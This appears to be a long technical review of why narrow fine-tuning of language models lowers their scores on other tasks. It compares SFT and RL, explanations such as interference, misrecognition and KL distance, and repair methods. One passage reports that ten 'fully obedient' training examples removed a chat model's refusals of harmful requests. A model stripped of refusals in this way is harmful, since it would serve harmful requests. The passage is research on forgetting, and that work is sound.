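| | Non-English meals | reply in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| | Requests not about food | no invented nutrients | 98.8 | 22.6 |

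On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the models went from solving about one in nine problems to more than half. But the eleven scores for general ability fell by an average of 33.2 points.

That average combines two kinds of test. Seven of the eleven scores depend on the form of the reply, and they fell by an average of 40.2 points. The other four (the three reading tests and ACPBench) depend on whether the answer is right, and they fell by an average of 20.8 points. The overall average also gives the two nutrition scores, which come from only three models, as much weight as scores from eight models. Weighting each score by its number of models reduces the average loss to 27.7 points.

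MGSM contains 250 problems from GSM8K translated into ten languages, and researchers normally use it to test arithmetic. Tang and colleagues checked only whether the model introduced its answer with the word for "answer" in the language of the question. The fall from 90.6% to 50.2% therefore doesn't show whether the model got worse at arithmetic in other languages, since a model could solve every problem and still score zero.

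The nutrition scores use a similar shortcut. The marking program looks for phrases such as "contributes about", which the prompt itself offers as a model of style. If a reply about a meal described in another language contains such a phrase, the program counts the reply as English. If a reply to a request unrelated to food contains one, the program counts the nutrients as invented. A reply in differently worded English would pass, so the check is more reliable at catching models that use these phrases often, and it may overstate the gap between the parent and fine-tuned models. The underlying fault is still real. One fine-tuned model responded to "Hello, world!" with an estimate of its carbohydrates, an error much like calling a body-mass function to find the area of a triangle.

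Worse formatting can still matter to users. One MathIF problem asked for the remainder of a polynomial division, written only in lowercase. The parent kept to lowercase but got the wrong remainder, while the fine-tuned model got the right remainder but broke the lowercase rule by calling it *R*. Across the benchmark, the share of replies that were both correct and properly formatted fell from 21.1% to 15.1%, even though far more of the answers were correct. On LiveCodeBenchIF, which adds a request for exactly three comment lines to each programming problem, the same combined measure rose from 6.4% to 15.2%, because the parents could solve so few of the problems.

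The reading tests are better evidence of lost ability because a second language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was correct. But some of the loss probably has another cause. The programming models wrote about 13,000 tokens on average before answering a CoQA question. Tang and colleagues capped the prompt and reply together at 32,768 tokens, and a model that reaches the cap before it finishes gives no answer. Also, half the questions in SQuAD2.0 and FQuAD2.0 have no answer in the passage, and a model trained always to produce a solution may have trouble saying so. One 14-billion-parameter model lost 73.4 points on CoQA but gained 41.8 on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are long written descriptions, so it is unlikely that the model could no longer read a short passage.

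### Counting the questions lost and gained

A benchmark's total score can hide losses as well as exaggerate them. If a model starts failing 60 questions it used to get right and starts answering 60 others correctly, its score does not change. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models with the models they were trained from, question by question, for almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They define forgetting, $F$, as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and "backward transfer", $BT$, as the share that go from wrong to right. The ordinary change in accuracy is $BT - F$.

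Some of these changes are luck. To correct for it, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. Wrong answers then make up $k-1$ of every $k$ guesses, so a model with accuracy $a$ has guessed right on a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. The expected share of questions that go from a lucky guess to a wrong answer is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

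and the formula for lucky gains comes to the same amount. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 70% on a four-option test, having lost 15% of the questions and gained 5%. The chance share is $(0.2/3)\times 0.3 = 0.02$, so the corrected figures are 13% lost and 3% gained.

Harmon and colleagues generated the models' answers with some randomness, as most chat services do, and the correction does not account for this additional source of chance. A model that gets a question right 70% of the time will go from right to wrong in 21% of pairs of runs, even with no training in between. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore be random variation.

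Even with that variation included, Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting than they expected from earlier work. Further pretraining on large collections of code or mathematics, which turned Qwen2.5 into Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, caused low to moderate forgetting, spread fairly evenly across subjects. Training base models (models that have not yet learned to follow instructions) to reason greatly improved their mathematics and logic, and caused mostly low forgetting except in the categories "knowledge" and "culture". The culture category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it provides little evidence about culture.

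The results varied more for models that could already follow instructions. The s1.1 and LIMO models, which learned to reason from small datasets, forgot very little and gained very little. OpenThinker models, trained on more and broader data, forgot a little but gained more. The OpenCodeReasoning models, trained on a large amount of programming data, forgot a lot and gained little. Six of the eight programming models in the comparison by Tang and colleagues appear to come from this family, so the average for programming models may overstate the usual effect of training on code.

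Harmon and colleagues read some of the failed replies and found that much of this forgetting came from the format of the answers. When the options were numbers, a model might reply with the number instead of the letter beside it, or put its answer inside Python code. The Qwen2.5-Coder models also appeared to have forgotten a great deal when the question came as a plain chat message, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples.

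### What a model can do and what it does by default

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 existing benchmarks to measure ability and behaviour separately. It sorts the results into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default (such as how long its replies are or what it refuses), and how reliably it carries out instructions, including calling functions and keeping track of a conversation.

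They applied it to seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, after training on legal or medical material. One form of training was SFT on 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. The table gives some results for legal SFT, averaged over the models in each family, as percentage changes from the parent's score, so a fall from 80 to 72 would appear as −10%.

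| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The largest changes are in style, and it is debatable whether they are losses. A lawyer may well prefer a short answer without bullet points. Lower coverage and the fall of up to 29.4% in Llama's scores in other languages are more clearly losses. The usual benchmarks can miss such losses. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher than its parent model on IFEval and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 16.4% lower on the multilingual tests.

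The models mostly kept their function-calling ability, except for Llama after SFT (−7.2%) and Qwen after DPO (−5.3%). Most of the failures in those two cases were in multi-turn tasks.

Thede and colleagues also ran a control that the function-calling studies lack. They trained the same models with the same settings on an equal amount of general material from Tulu 3, a public collection. If the legal text were causing the damage, the general material should have done less. It did less damage to some abilities and more to others. The contrast was weak because half of the legal training set was also general material, but removing that half gave similarly mixed results. This suggests that much of the loss comes from further SFT, whatever its subject.

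The training method made a clearer difference. Under matched training conditions, the average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with SFT. In a smaller trial with RL, average losses were close to those with DPO, although some models got noticeably worse at following instructions.

### SFT and RL on the same parent

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, made the most direct comparison of SFT and RL. They trained the same parent model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems with each method. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote out its reasoning on each problem, and the parent learned to imitate the solutions that reached the right answer. For RL, the model being trained wrote 16 solutions to each problem and earned a reward for those with the right answer. The RL objective did not penalize the model for moving away from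 the parent.

| Test | Parent | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
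| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved mathematical skill by almost the same amount. Outside mathematics, the RL model scored higher than its parent model on all ten tests, while the SFT model scored lower than the parent on six.

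Some of these scores are not reliable measures of ability. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3% because it hardly ever gave an answer the harness could recognise. The parent has the same problem on ACPBench, where its 10.7% is below chance, and on CoQA, where the parents tested by Tang and colleagues averaged 95.9% with a more lenient judge. Some of the apparent transfer from mathematics is therefore a base model learning to finish an answer properly. The results on LiveCodeBench are harder to explain this way, because a program has to run and pass its tests, and the RL model scored almost 19 points higher than the SFT model.

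Huan and colleagues also ran SFT on solutions that the larger model wrote without extended reasoning. The resulting model learned much less, reaching only 16.0% on AIME 2024, but its IFEval score still dropped to 41.4%. Fine-tuning can evidently cause most of the loss in instruction following without producing most of the gain in mathematics.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. A higher learning rate means larger training steps, which can themselves cause more forgetting. Both rates are typical for their methods, so the result is still informative about SFT and RL as people usually practise them.

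A survey of released models in the same paper supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Huan and colleagues calculated an index for each model by dividing its average relative change on the non-reasoning tests (the last four in the table) by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. However, every RL model started from a base model, while seven of the nine SFT models started from one that had already learned to follow instructions and so had more non-reasoning ability to lose. The index can also mislead when the gain in mathematics is small. The SFT model trained without extended reasoning gets −250 and the one trained with it gets −41, although the first scores higher on three of the four tests.

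Tang and colleagues also measured IFEval scores for eleven models trained with RL. The average barely changed, from 42.8% to 42.6%, and no model lost more than 3.5 points. But the parent models had already been trained to imitate long reasoning, and the smaller parent scored only 36.8% before RL. If SFT had already lowered the parents' scores, there was less room for RL to lower them further.

Harmon and colleagues seem to disagree. They found that SFT and RL produced similar patterns of forgetting and reported the two together. The choice of tests may explain much of the difference. The s1.1 and LIMO models barely changed on Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, where the prompt specified how to write the final line. On Huan and colleagues' index, s1.1-32B scored −36.8 and LIMO-32B scored −6.7. These results are compatible if SFT on reasoning leaves a model able to pick the right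 option but changes how it behaves on tasks that call for another kind of reply.

### A small model and the points of the compass

Nearly all the experiments so far required the model to write its answer, so the required format may have affected the results. Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt in *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?*, a study small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter chat model, to answer questions such as which way the lake lies if you are walking south along its east shore. The benchmark has 5,760 questions built from six sentence patterns. Before this fine-tuning, the model got 4.4% of them right, which is worse than guessing among eight directions, because it tended to repeat a direction named in the question. After full-parameter training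 on a specially designed dataset, it got all of them right.

To find out what the model was learning, Andreakis and colleagues also trained eleven versions on different parts of the benchmark. They ran these versions on three general tests: PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense, and ARC's easy and challenge sets of science questions. The harness scored the likelihood a model assigned to each answer, not a written reply, so a model that habitually replied "north" could still get credit for favouring the right answer.

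| Test | Guessing | Parent | Eleven trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 72.0 | 65.3 to 70.3 |
| ARC-Easy | about 25 | 68.9 | 50.1 to 61.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25 | 35.2 | 27.0 to 30.8 |

Every trained version scored lower than the parent model on every test. Andreakis and colleagues call the losses minor and conclude that the model's core reasoning is intact. That is fair for PIQA, but on ARC-Challenge the parent scored only about ten points above guessing. The trained versions lost between 43% and 81% of that margin, which left the worst of them two points above chance.

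Versions that learned the target skill better did not tend to forget more. The version that lost most on PIQA was trained on questions that left out two of the eight directions, and it got only a third of its test questions right. The version that lost least on both PIQA and ARC-Challenge was trained on about 960 questions, all with the same sentence pattern, while most of the others were trained on several thousand. The amount of training may matter more here than success at the task, though each version was trained only once. The final model, which had the perfect score, was not among the eleven. It was trained on more than 100,000 questions, so its losses could be larger.

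### Which abilities fall and which hold

SFT most consistently weakens instruction following. In the models that Tang and colleagues tested, IFEval scores fell by 19 points after training on mathematics and by 30 after training on code. They fell by 27 in the experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base. The law-trained models in CapTrack also got worse at following instructions, though only slightly for Gemma and Qwen. The ability to reply in the user's language is also easily lost, and English-only training data is a likely cause.

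Knowledge declines less, at least in models with several billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues mostly found low to moderate forgetting on multiple-choice questions, and Thede and colleagues traced most of the decline in their knowledge group to mathematics and code rather than facts. Similarly, TriviaQA scores changed least in the function-calling experiments of Hao and colleagues. The compass study is the main exception, perhaps because its one-billion-parameter model has less spare capacity. Harmon and colleagues saw less forgetting in larger models, but Thede and colleagues saw no consistent trend between 4 and 80 billion parameters.

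Skills close to the one being trained often improve. Training on mathematics raised scores in graduate-level science under both SFT and RL, and the models Harmon and colleagues examined improved at logic. The effect on programming is less predictable, since training on the same mathematics problems lowered LiveCodeBench scores under SFT and raised them under RL.

The starting point can even reverse the sign of a result. ACPBench scores fell by 11 points in the programming models and rose by 58 in the SFT model trained on mathematics. The two teams used different question formats, but their parent models differed more. The programming models' parents already answered planning questions well, while Qwen3-14B-Base scored worse than chance and was almost certain to improve once it learned to give an answer. A function-calling model built on a base model could show the same kind of gain, which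 would reveal little about how function-calling training affects a finished chat model.

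## Why narrow training lowers other scores

Before-and-after scores show that a model has got worse at something, but not what happened inside it. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Training on a new skill may disturb weights that other skills also need (interference). The model may keep its old abilities but treat every prompt as part of the new task (misrecognition). Forgetting may depend on how far training moves the model's outputs from those of the original model (distance). Or the model may have no room left for a new skill (capacity). The explanations overlap, and differ most over whether a lost ability can come back.

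### Interference between skills that share weights

Hao and colleagues looked for interference in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose GSM8K score fell by 53 points after full-parameter training on API-Bank. They began with hidden states, the lists of numbers in which each layer of a network represents the text so far. For an ability $t$, such as arithmetic, they took 1,000 prompts, each made of an instruction and part of a correct answer. They recorded the hidden state $H$ at the last token of each prompt $m$, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference at each layer $l$:

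$$ICC_t^l=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{m}\left(H^l_{\text{tuned}}(m)-H^l_{\text{parent}}(m)\right)$$

The result is a vector that gives the direction in which training pushed the model's representation of arithmetic prompts. They computed the same vector for tool prompts and for other abilities, then compared pairs by their cosine similarity:

$$\text{Sim}(a,b)=\frac{ICC_a\cdot ICC_b}{|ICC_a|\,|ICC_b|}$$

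This measure is 1 if training pushed both kinds of prompt in the same direction, 0 if the two directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The shifts for general tasks were positively correlated with the shift for tool prompts, more strongly than in a comparison model trained on code. Hao and colleagues suggest that the tuned model no longer separates tool prompts from other prompts. But a shared direction is weak evidence of harm by itself, since training could add the same harmless offset to every prompt.

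They then asked which parts of the network each ability depends on. One way to find out is to set a component (here, one weight matrix) to zero and see how much the model's error $L$ on examples of that ability changes. Doing this for every matrix would be slow, so they estimated the change from the gradient:

$$I_h=\left|L(\theta)-L(\theta\mid\theta_h=0)\right|\approx\left|\theta_h^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_h}\right|$$

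where $\theta_h$ stands for the weights in component $h$ and $\theta$ for all the weights. For each ability they sorted the components into three equal groups by importance and measured how far the groups for different abilities overlapped, using the number of shared components divided by the number in either group. Two random thirds would score about 0.2. The real groups overlapped more than that, so the components that matter for arithmetic also tend to matter for code and conversation.

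In the most direct test, researchers replaced the most important 20% of the original model's components with the versions from the fine-tuned model. GSM8K fell from 79.5% to 64.6%, HumanEval from 59.2% to 51.8% and MT-Bench from 80.1 to 72.5, while TriviaQA did not fall. Swapping in less important components did less damage. Replacing the most important components therefore produced a 15-point drop on GSM8K, compared with 53 points for the fully tuned model. But components from differently trained models may also work badly together for reasons unrelated to tool use, and the researchers did not test for this by, for example, swapping in components from a model trained on something else.

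Training only part of the network gave less consistent results. Llama-3 scored 71.7% on GSM8K after full-parameter training of the most important fifth, and 81.2%, slightly above the original, after training of the least important fifth. But training the least important fifth lowered the TriviaQA score by five points, compared with less than one for the most important fifth, and produced fewer correct function calls (57.4% against 66.1%). With LoRA, training the least important fifth lowered the MT-Bench score more than training the most important fifth. Shared components seem to account for much of the loss in arithmetic, but not for the full pattern of results.

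Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer chemistry questions before and after training on science questions. The original model used 297 heads, just over half of the total. After SFT, the model used about 265, including 52% of the original 297. After SFT followed by RL, it used about 296, including 68% of the original 297, and it kept more of its earlier abilities than after SFT alone.

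The 52% overlap is close to chance, since a random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the original ones and a random choice of 296 would include 51%. Either SFT almost completely reorganised how the model answers chemistry questions, or the search is too noisy to find the same heads twice even in an unchanged model. These heads are also the ones used for the target skill, so the overlap doesn't directly show what happened to the heads behind other abilities.

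### Abilities that survive but no longer come into use

A model has to work out what kind of task a prompt sets before it can do the task. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate these two steps. In simplified form, the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,\tau)$$

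where $\tau$ is the task that the model takes the prompt to be. Suppose a model solves 80% of arithmetic problems when it treats them as arithmetic and none when it tries to write a function call. If fine-tuning cuts the share of problems that it treats as arithmetic from 100% to 30%, its score drops from 80% to 24%, even though it can still do arithmetic as well as before.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan offer this kind of explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). According to the summary in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned model infers the wrong task from the prompt, and a carefully chosen prompt can bring back abilities that seemed lost. Rewording a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any ability that comes back must still have been in the model.

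Jiang and colleagues tested the idea by changing hidden states instead of prompts. They fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of language tasks and extracted a "function vector" for each task. They did this by showing the model worked examples, finding the ten attention heads that most influenced the right answer, and summing those heads' average outputs. Adding the vector to the hidden state during a new prompt steers the model toward that task. When they added the original model's HellaSwag vector to fine-tuned models, HellaSwag scores rose by 7.3 points on average in one experiment. Subtracting the vector of the newly trained task raised another model's score from 39.5 to 49.1. These gains are somewhat inflated because the team tried five layers each time and reported the best. However, neither change gave the model any new information about the HellaSwag questions.

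Some scores also recovered without training meant to restore them. Llama-2-7B-chat's score for counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after training on two tasks, then rose to 122% after training on two more. This suggests the ability had not been erased, because training on other tasks would be unlikely to restore it.

After training on classification tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat's HellaSwag score fell further with five worked examples in the prompt (from 59.0 to 24.2) than without them (from 57.9 to 47.4). This fits less well with the idea that the model merely mistakes one task for another, because worked examples should help it recognise the right one. Jiang and colleagues argue that training had also distorted the way the model infers a task from examples. They may be right, in which case failure on a prompt doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability.

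In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test with invented facts. They trained a new language model on details such as the birthdays, universities and employers of 100,000 fictional people. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, which added no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on questions about the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps.

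To check whether the model still had the facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it at different points in this last stage. They briefly retrained each copy on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so a model that had lost those facts should have failed. But accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for copies from the end of training. Nearly all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of access, which the team calls "spurious forgetting", and only about four points look like lost facts.

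They found a similar effect in Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals of harmful requests. Training on ten examples that gave the model a new, fully obedient identity cut its refusal rate from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence, because refusing is a simple behaviour that a model might learn from ten examples even if it had completely lost the original behaviour. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that such changes are fast because the link between a task and the right behaviour depends largely on the first few tokens of the reply. For example, a reply that opens with a bracket instead of a sentence will continue as a function call.

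Facts about fictional people are convenient to study because a model either has a birthday stored or doesn't. They don't establish whether a skill such as multi-step arithmetic survives equally well, but the repair methods described below help to show this.

### Distance from the parent model

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the parent gives each possible next token $y$ the probability $P_0(y)$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $P(y)$, then

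$$KL(P_0\,\|\,P)=\sum_y P_0(y)\ln\frac{P_0(y)}{P(y)}$$

Suppose the parent begins its replies to some prompt with a word 80% of the time and with an opening bracket 20% of the time. If the fine-tuned model's probabilities are 60% and 40%, the divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.09$$

If the probabilities after fine-tuning are 10% and 90%, the value is about 1.36. If fine-tuning leaves them unchanged, the value is zero. Averaging this value over many prompts gives a distance between the original and fine-tuned models.

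Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models predicts how much a model forgets, even when they measured it only on prompts from the new task. They first showed this in a small image network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different sets of answers were equally good. As the network learned, they measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing. When they plotted this forgetting against KL divergence, networks trained with SFT and with RL fell on a single curve, and KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

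Other measures explained much less of the variation. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and the size of the change in hidden activations explained 52% to 55%. The second result is a reason for caution about explanations based on hidden states, although Hao and colleagues studied the direction of the change, not its size.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, on science questions and on ToolAlpaca, one of the two tool collections in the CITI experiments. They did dozens of runs with different settings and tested the trained models on six general benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. As the new skill improved, the general scores stayed nearly constant with RL but fell with SFT. In the SFT runs on tool use, they fell fast as the model approached its highest accuracy on that skill. These results supply some of the evidence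 on RL that the five function-calling studies lack. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy estimates, but other causes are possible.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own answers. Suppose a model answers a request with a correct call in style A 30% of the time, a correct call in style B 10% of the time and a wrong call otherwise. RL rewards both styles, so it tends to keep their proportions and move toward 75% A and 25% B. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution with only correct answers is closer to the starting one. They measure distance by KL divergence from the new distribution to the old, the reverse of the direction above. In this example the distance is $\ln 2.5\approx 0.92$. If another model wrote the SFT examples and always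 used style B, SFT would move the model a distance of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ for the same accuracy.

Two further experiments support this account. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. On science questions, they compared training methods that do and don't penalise wrong answers. The penalty had little effect on forgetting, but training on the model's own fresh samples reduced it substantially. The answers in the training data, rather than the reward, seem to protect the model.

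*Retaining by Doing* also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on MMLU questions, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5. RL raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering its scores on the other tests. Removing the usual KL penalty from the RL objective made little difference in most settings. This is consistent with the distance explanation, since RL may stay close to the parent model without a penalty. However, the paper also reports that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in its experiments.

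A sharper problem comes from one of their comparisons, which ran SFT on correct answers written by the starting model. By the proof above, these answers come from the closest fully correct distribution, so the model should have forgotten little, but it forgot a lot. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set of answers makes a model memorise them, which moves it well past the distribution they came from. The learning rate may also have mattered, because a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, though the model then learned the new task less well. Measuring the KL divergence of the models trained on fixed answers would show whether they are an exception.

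Several 2026 papers tested the distance explanation further. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) partly supports it. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, models became less safe and less helpful as their KL divergence from the parent grew, but larger models declined less, so distance alone doesn't determine how much a model declines.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, challenge the idea that RL protects a model by its nature. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes both images and text, on five visual tasks in turn. Its average on eleven outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with a common form of RL and to 44.9% with SFT. RL still did less harm, but a loss of six points is not negligible. Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks, because a model could stay close to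 its parent on new prompts and drift on others. They prove that the fall in the average reward on an old task cannot exceed

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{KL}}$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of a reply in tokens and $\overline{KL}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. The logic is sound, but the guarantee is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and replies of up to 100 tokens, it rules out a loss of more than ten points only if the divergence per token is below 0.0002. Most of the runs in *Robust Policy Optimization* stayed below 0.3, a level at which the formula rules out nothing.

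In the experiment by Rojas Nunez and colleagues, the RL model had a larger KL divergence from the parent than the SFT model did, yet it kept more of its earlier abilities. However, they measured the divergence on old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim concerns divergence on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also studied only one 3-billion-parameter model, and its RL stage started from the SFT model, so the two methods did not have the same starting point.

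Even where KL divergence predicts forgetting well, it doesn't explain what causes it. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on the new task disturbs older knowledge. Interference and misrecognition are both possible explanations.

### Capacity and learning rate

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can be too full to learn without forgetting in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They cite earlier estimates that language models store roughly two to four bits of information per parameter. They trained two very small models mostly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. The first model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second, which was nearly full, got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish.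 Larger models that started from the same level of skill also forgot less.

This shows that limited capacity can force a model to forget, but it probably isn't why function-calling training does so much damage. At two bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold about 2 gigabytes. The 2,000 phone requests that Ran and colleagues used, or the 1,740 industrial examples in the study by Shemla and colleagues, take up a few megabytes at most. Even a full model should lose only a tiny part of its knowledge by storing them. In an experiment by Marek and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware description language, lowered its scores on general knowledge and science. Penalizing changes in its predictions on text it had generated removed almost all of that loss, so the model had room for both Verilog and its earlier knowledge.

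How the model is trained seems to matter more in such cases. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small model at different learning rates until all reached the same level in Spanish. The copies trained at higher rates had lost more of their English. Huan and colleagues used very different learning rates for SFT and RL, so this result adds to the doubt about their comparison. Lower rates require proportionally more training steps, and below a certain point, reducing the rate further brings little benefit.

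### How much ability repair methods recover

If a repair can restore an ability without teaching it again, fine-tuning had not destroyed that ability. Two methods from 2026, which repair models in different ways, provide such evidence.

Abro and Tahir subtract the parent model's weights from the fine-tuned weights to get $\Delta=W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{parent}}$. They split the $\Delta$ for each weight matrix into independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. They assume that a few strong patterns carry the new skill and that the many weak ones are noise left over from training. Their method keeps only the patterns above a threshold, about 2.86 times the median strength for a square matrix, and adds them to the parent's weights. It needs no data or further training.

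They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested all fourteen resulting models on nine general benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least three points. The repair recovered 80.9% of the lost points on average and kept 97.3% of the accuracy on the target task. In the worst case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions had cut its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered 87.6% of that loss, bringing the score back to about 82%.

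The method takes most of each repaired matrix from the parent, so it could bring back an ability that the fine-tuned weights no longer held. The recovery therefore doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model had kept its arithmetic ability. It does show that most of the damage was unnecessary, since it could be undone without losing the new skill. This is evidence against both limited capacity and any strong form of interference in which one skill must displace another. The noise assumption is less secure, because a plain average of the two sets of weights recovered nearly as much (76.3%) and kept 97.5% of the target accuracy, though it gave up more of the improvements that fine-tuning had brought on other tests.

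The noise account also can't explain forgetting under LoRA. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has at most 16 patterns with nonzero strength, so the median strength is zero. The threshold is therefore zero too, and the filter removes nothing. Yet the LoRA-trained models in the study by Shemla and colleagues lost 17 and 29 points.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged, including any LoRA weights. It adds a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that reads the model's hidden states and corrects the last one before the model chooses a token. A gate weakens the correction on prompts from the target domain. Another network, trained on nine other fine-tuned models, generates the side network from a record of how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on 150 general prompts. Tang and colleagues tested this generating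 network on three models not used in its training.

Repair reportedly raised the damaged models from about 82% to 93.4% of their parents' average score on 15 general benchmarks. The repaired models also kept 99.5% of their score in the target domain.

| Parent model | Parent's score | After fine-tuning | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 77% |
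| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 50% |

Some of this recovery is new learning, because the side networks that the generator imitates learned from labelled examples of general tasks. Some scores ended up well above the parent model's. On one test, the parent scored 51.4%, a Qwen model fine-tuned from it to classify legal text scored 53.8%, and the repaired model scored 65.4%.

The gains in mathematics and programming after the repair are harder to explain as new learning. After training on a task that sorts voice commands into seven types, the Qwen model scored 0.0% on competition mathematics problems and 1.8% on HumanEval. The repair raised these scores to 35.8% and 36.0%, compared with 39.3% and 56.1% for the parent model. A side network with fewer than 10 million parameters could hardly contain that much mathematics, so most of the ability must have survived in the fine-tuned model.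 Llama recovered less. Its mathematics score rose from 0.0% to 9.4%, compared with 19.9% for its parent. The rest of its ability may be lost, or it may still be in the model and the repair failed to restore it.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Interference and misrecognition can be reconciled. The components that many skills share may include those that recognise the task, and Hao and colleagues themselves interpret the hidden states as showing that the model confuses one kind of prompt with another. The two explanations differ in what they predict about recovery. If training has overwritten an ability, only teaching it again will help, whereas a suppressed ability should return after a small intervention that contains none of the lost material.

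| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interference that erases | The model relearns the lost skill no faster than one that never had it | Brief training on unrelated material restores the skill |
| Misrecognition | A reworded prompt or a few unrelated examples restore the skill | The score stays low even when the model clearly attempts the right task |
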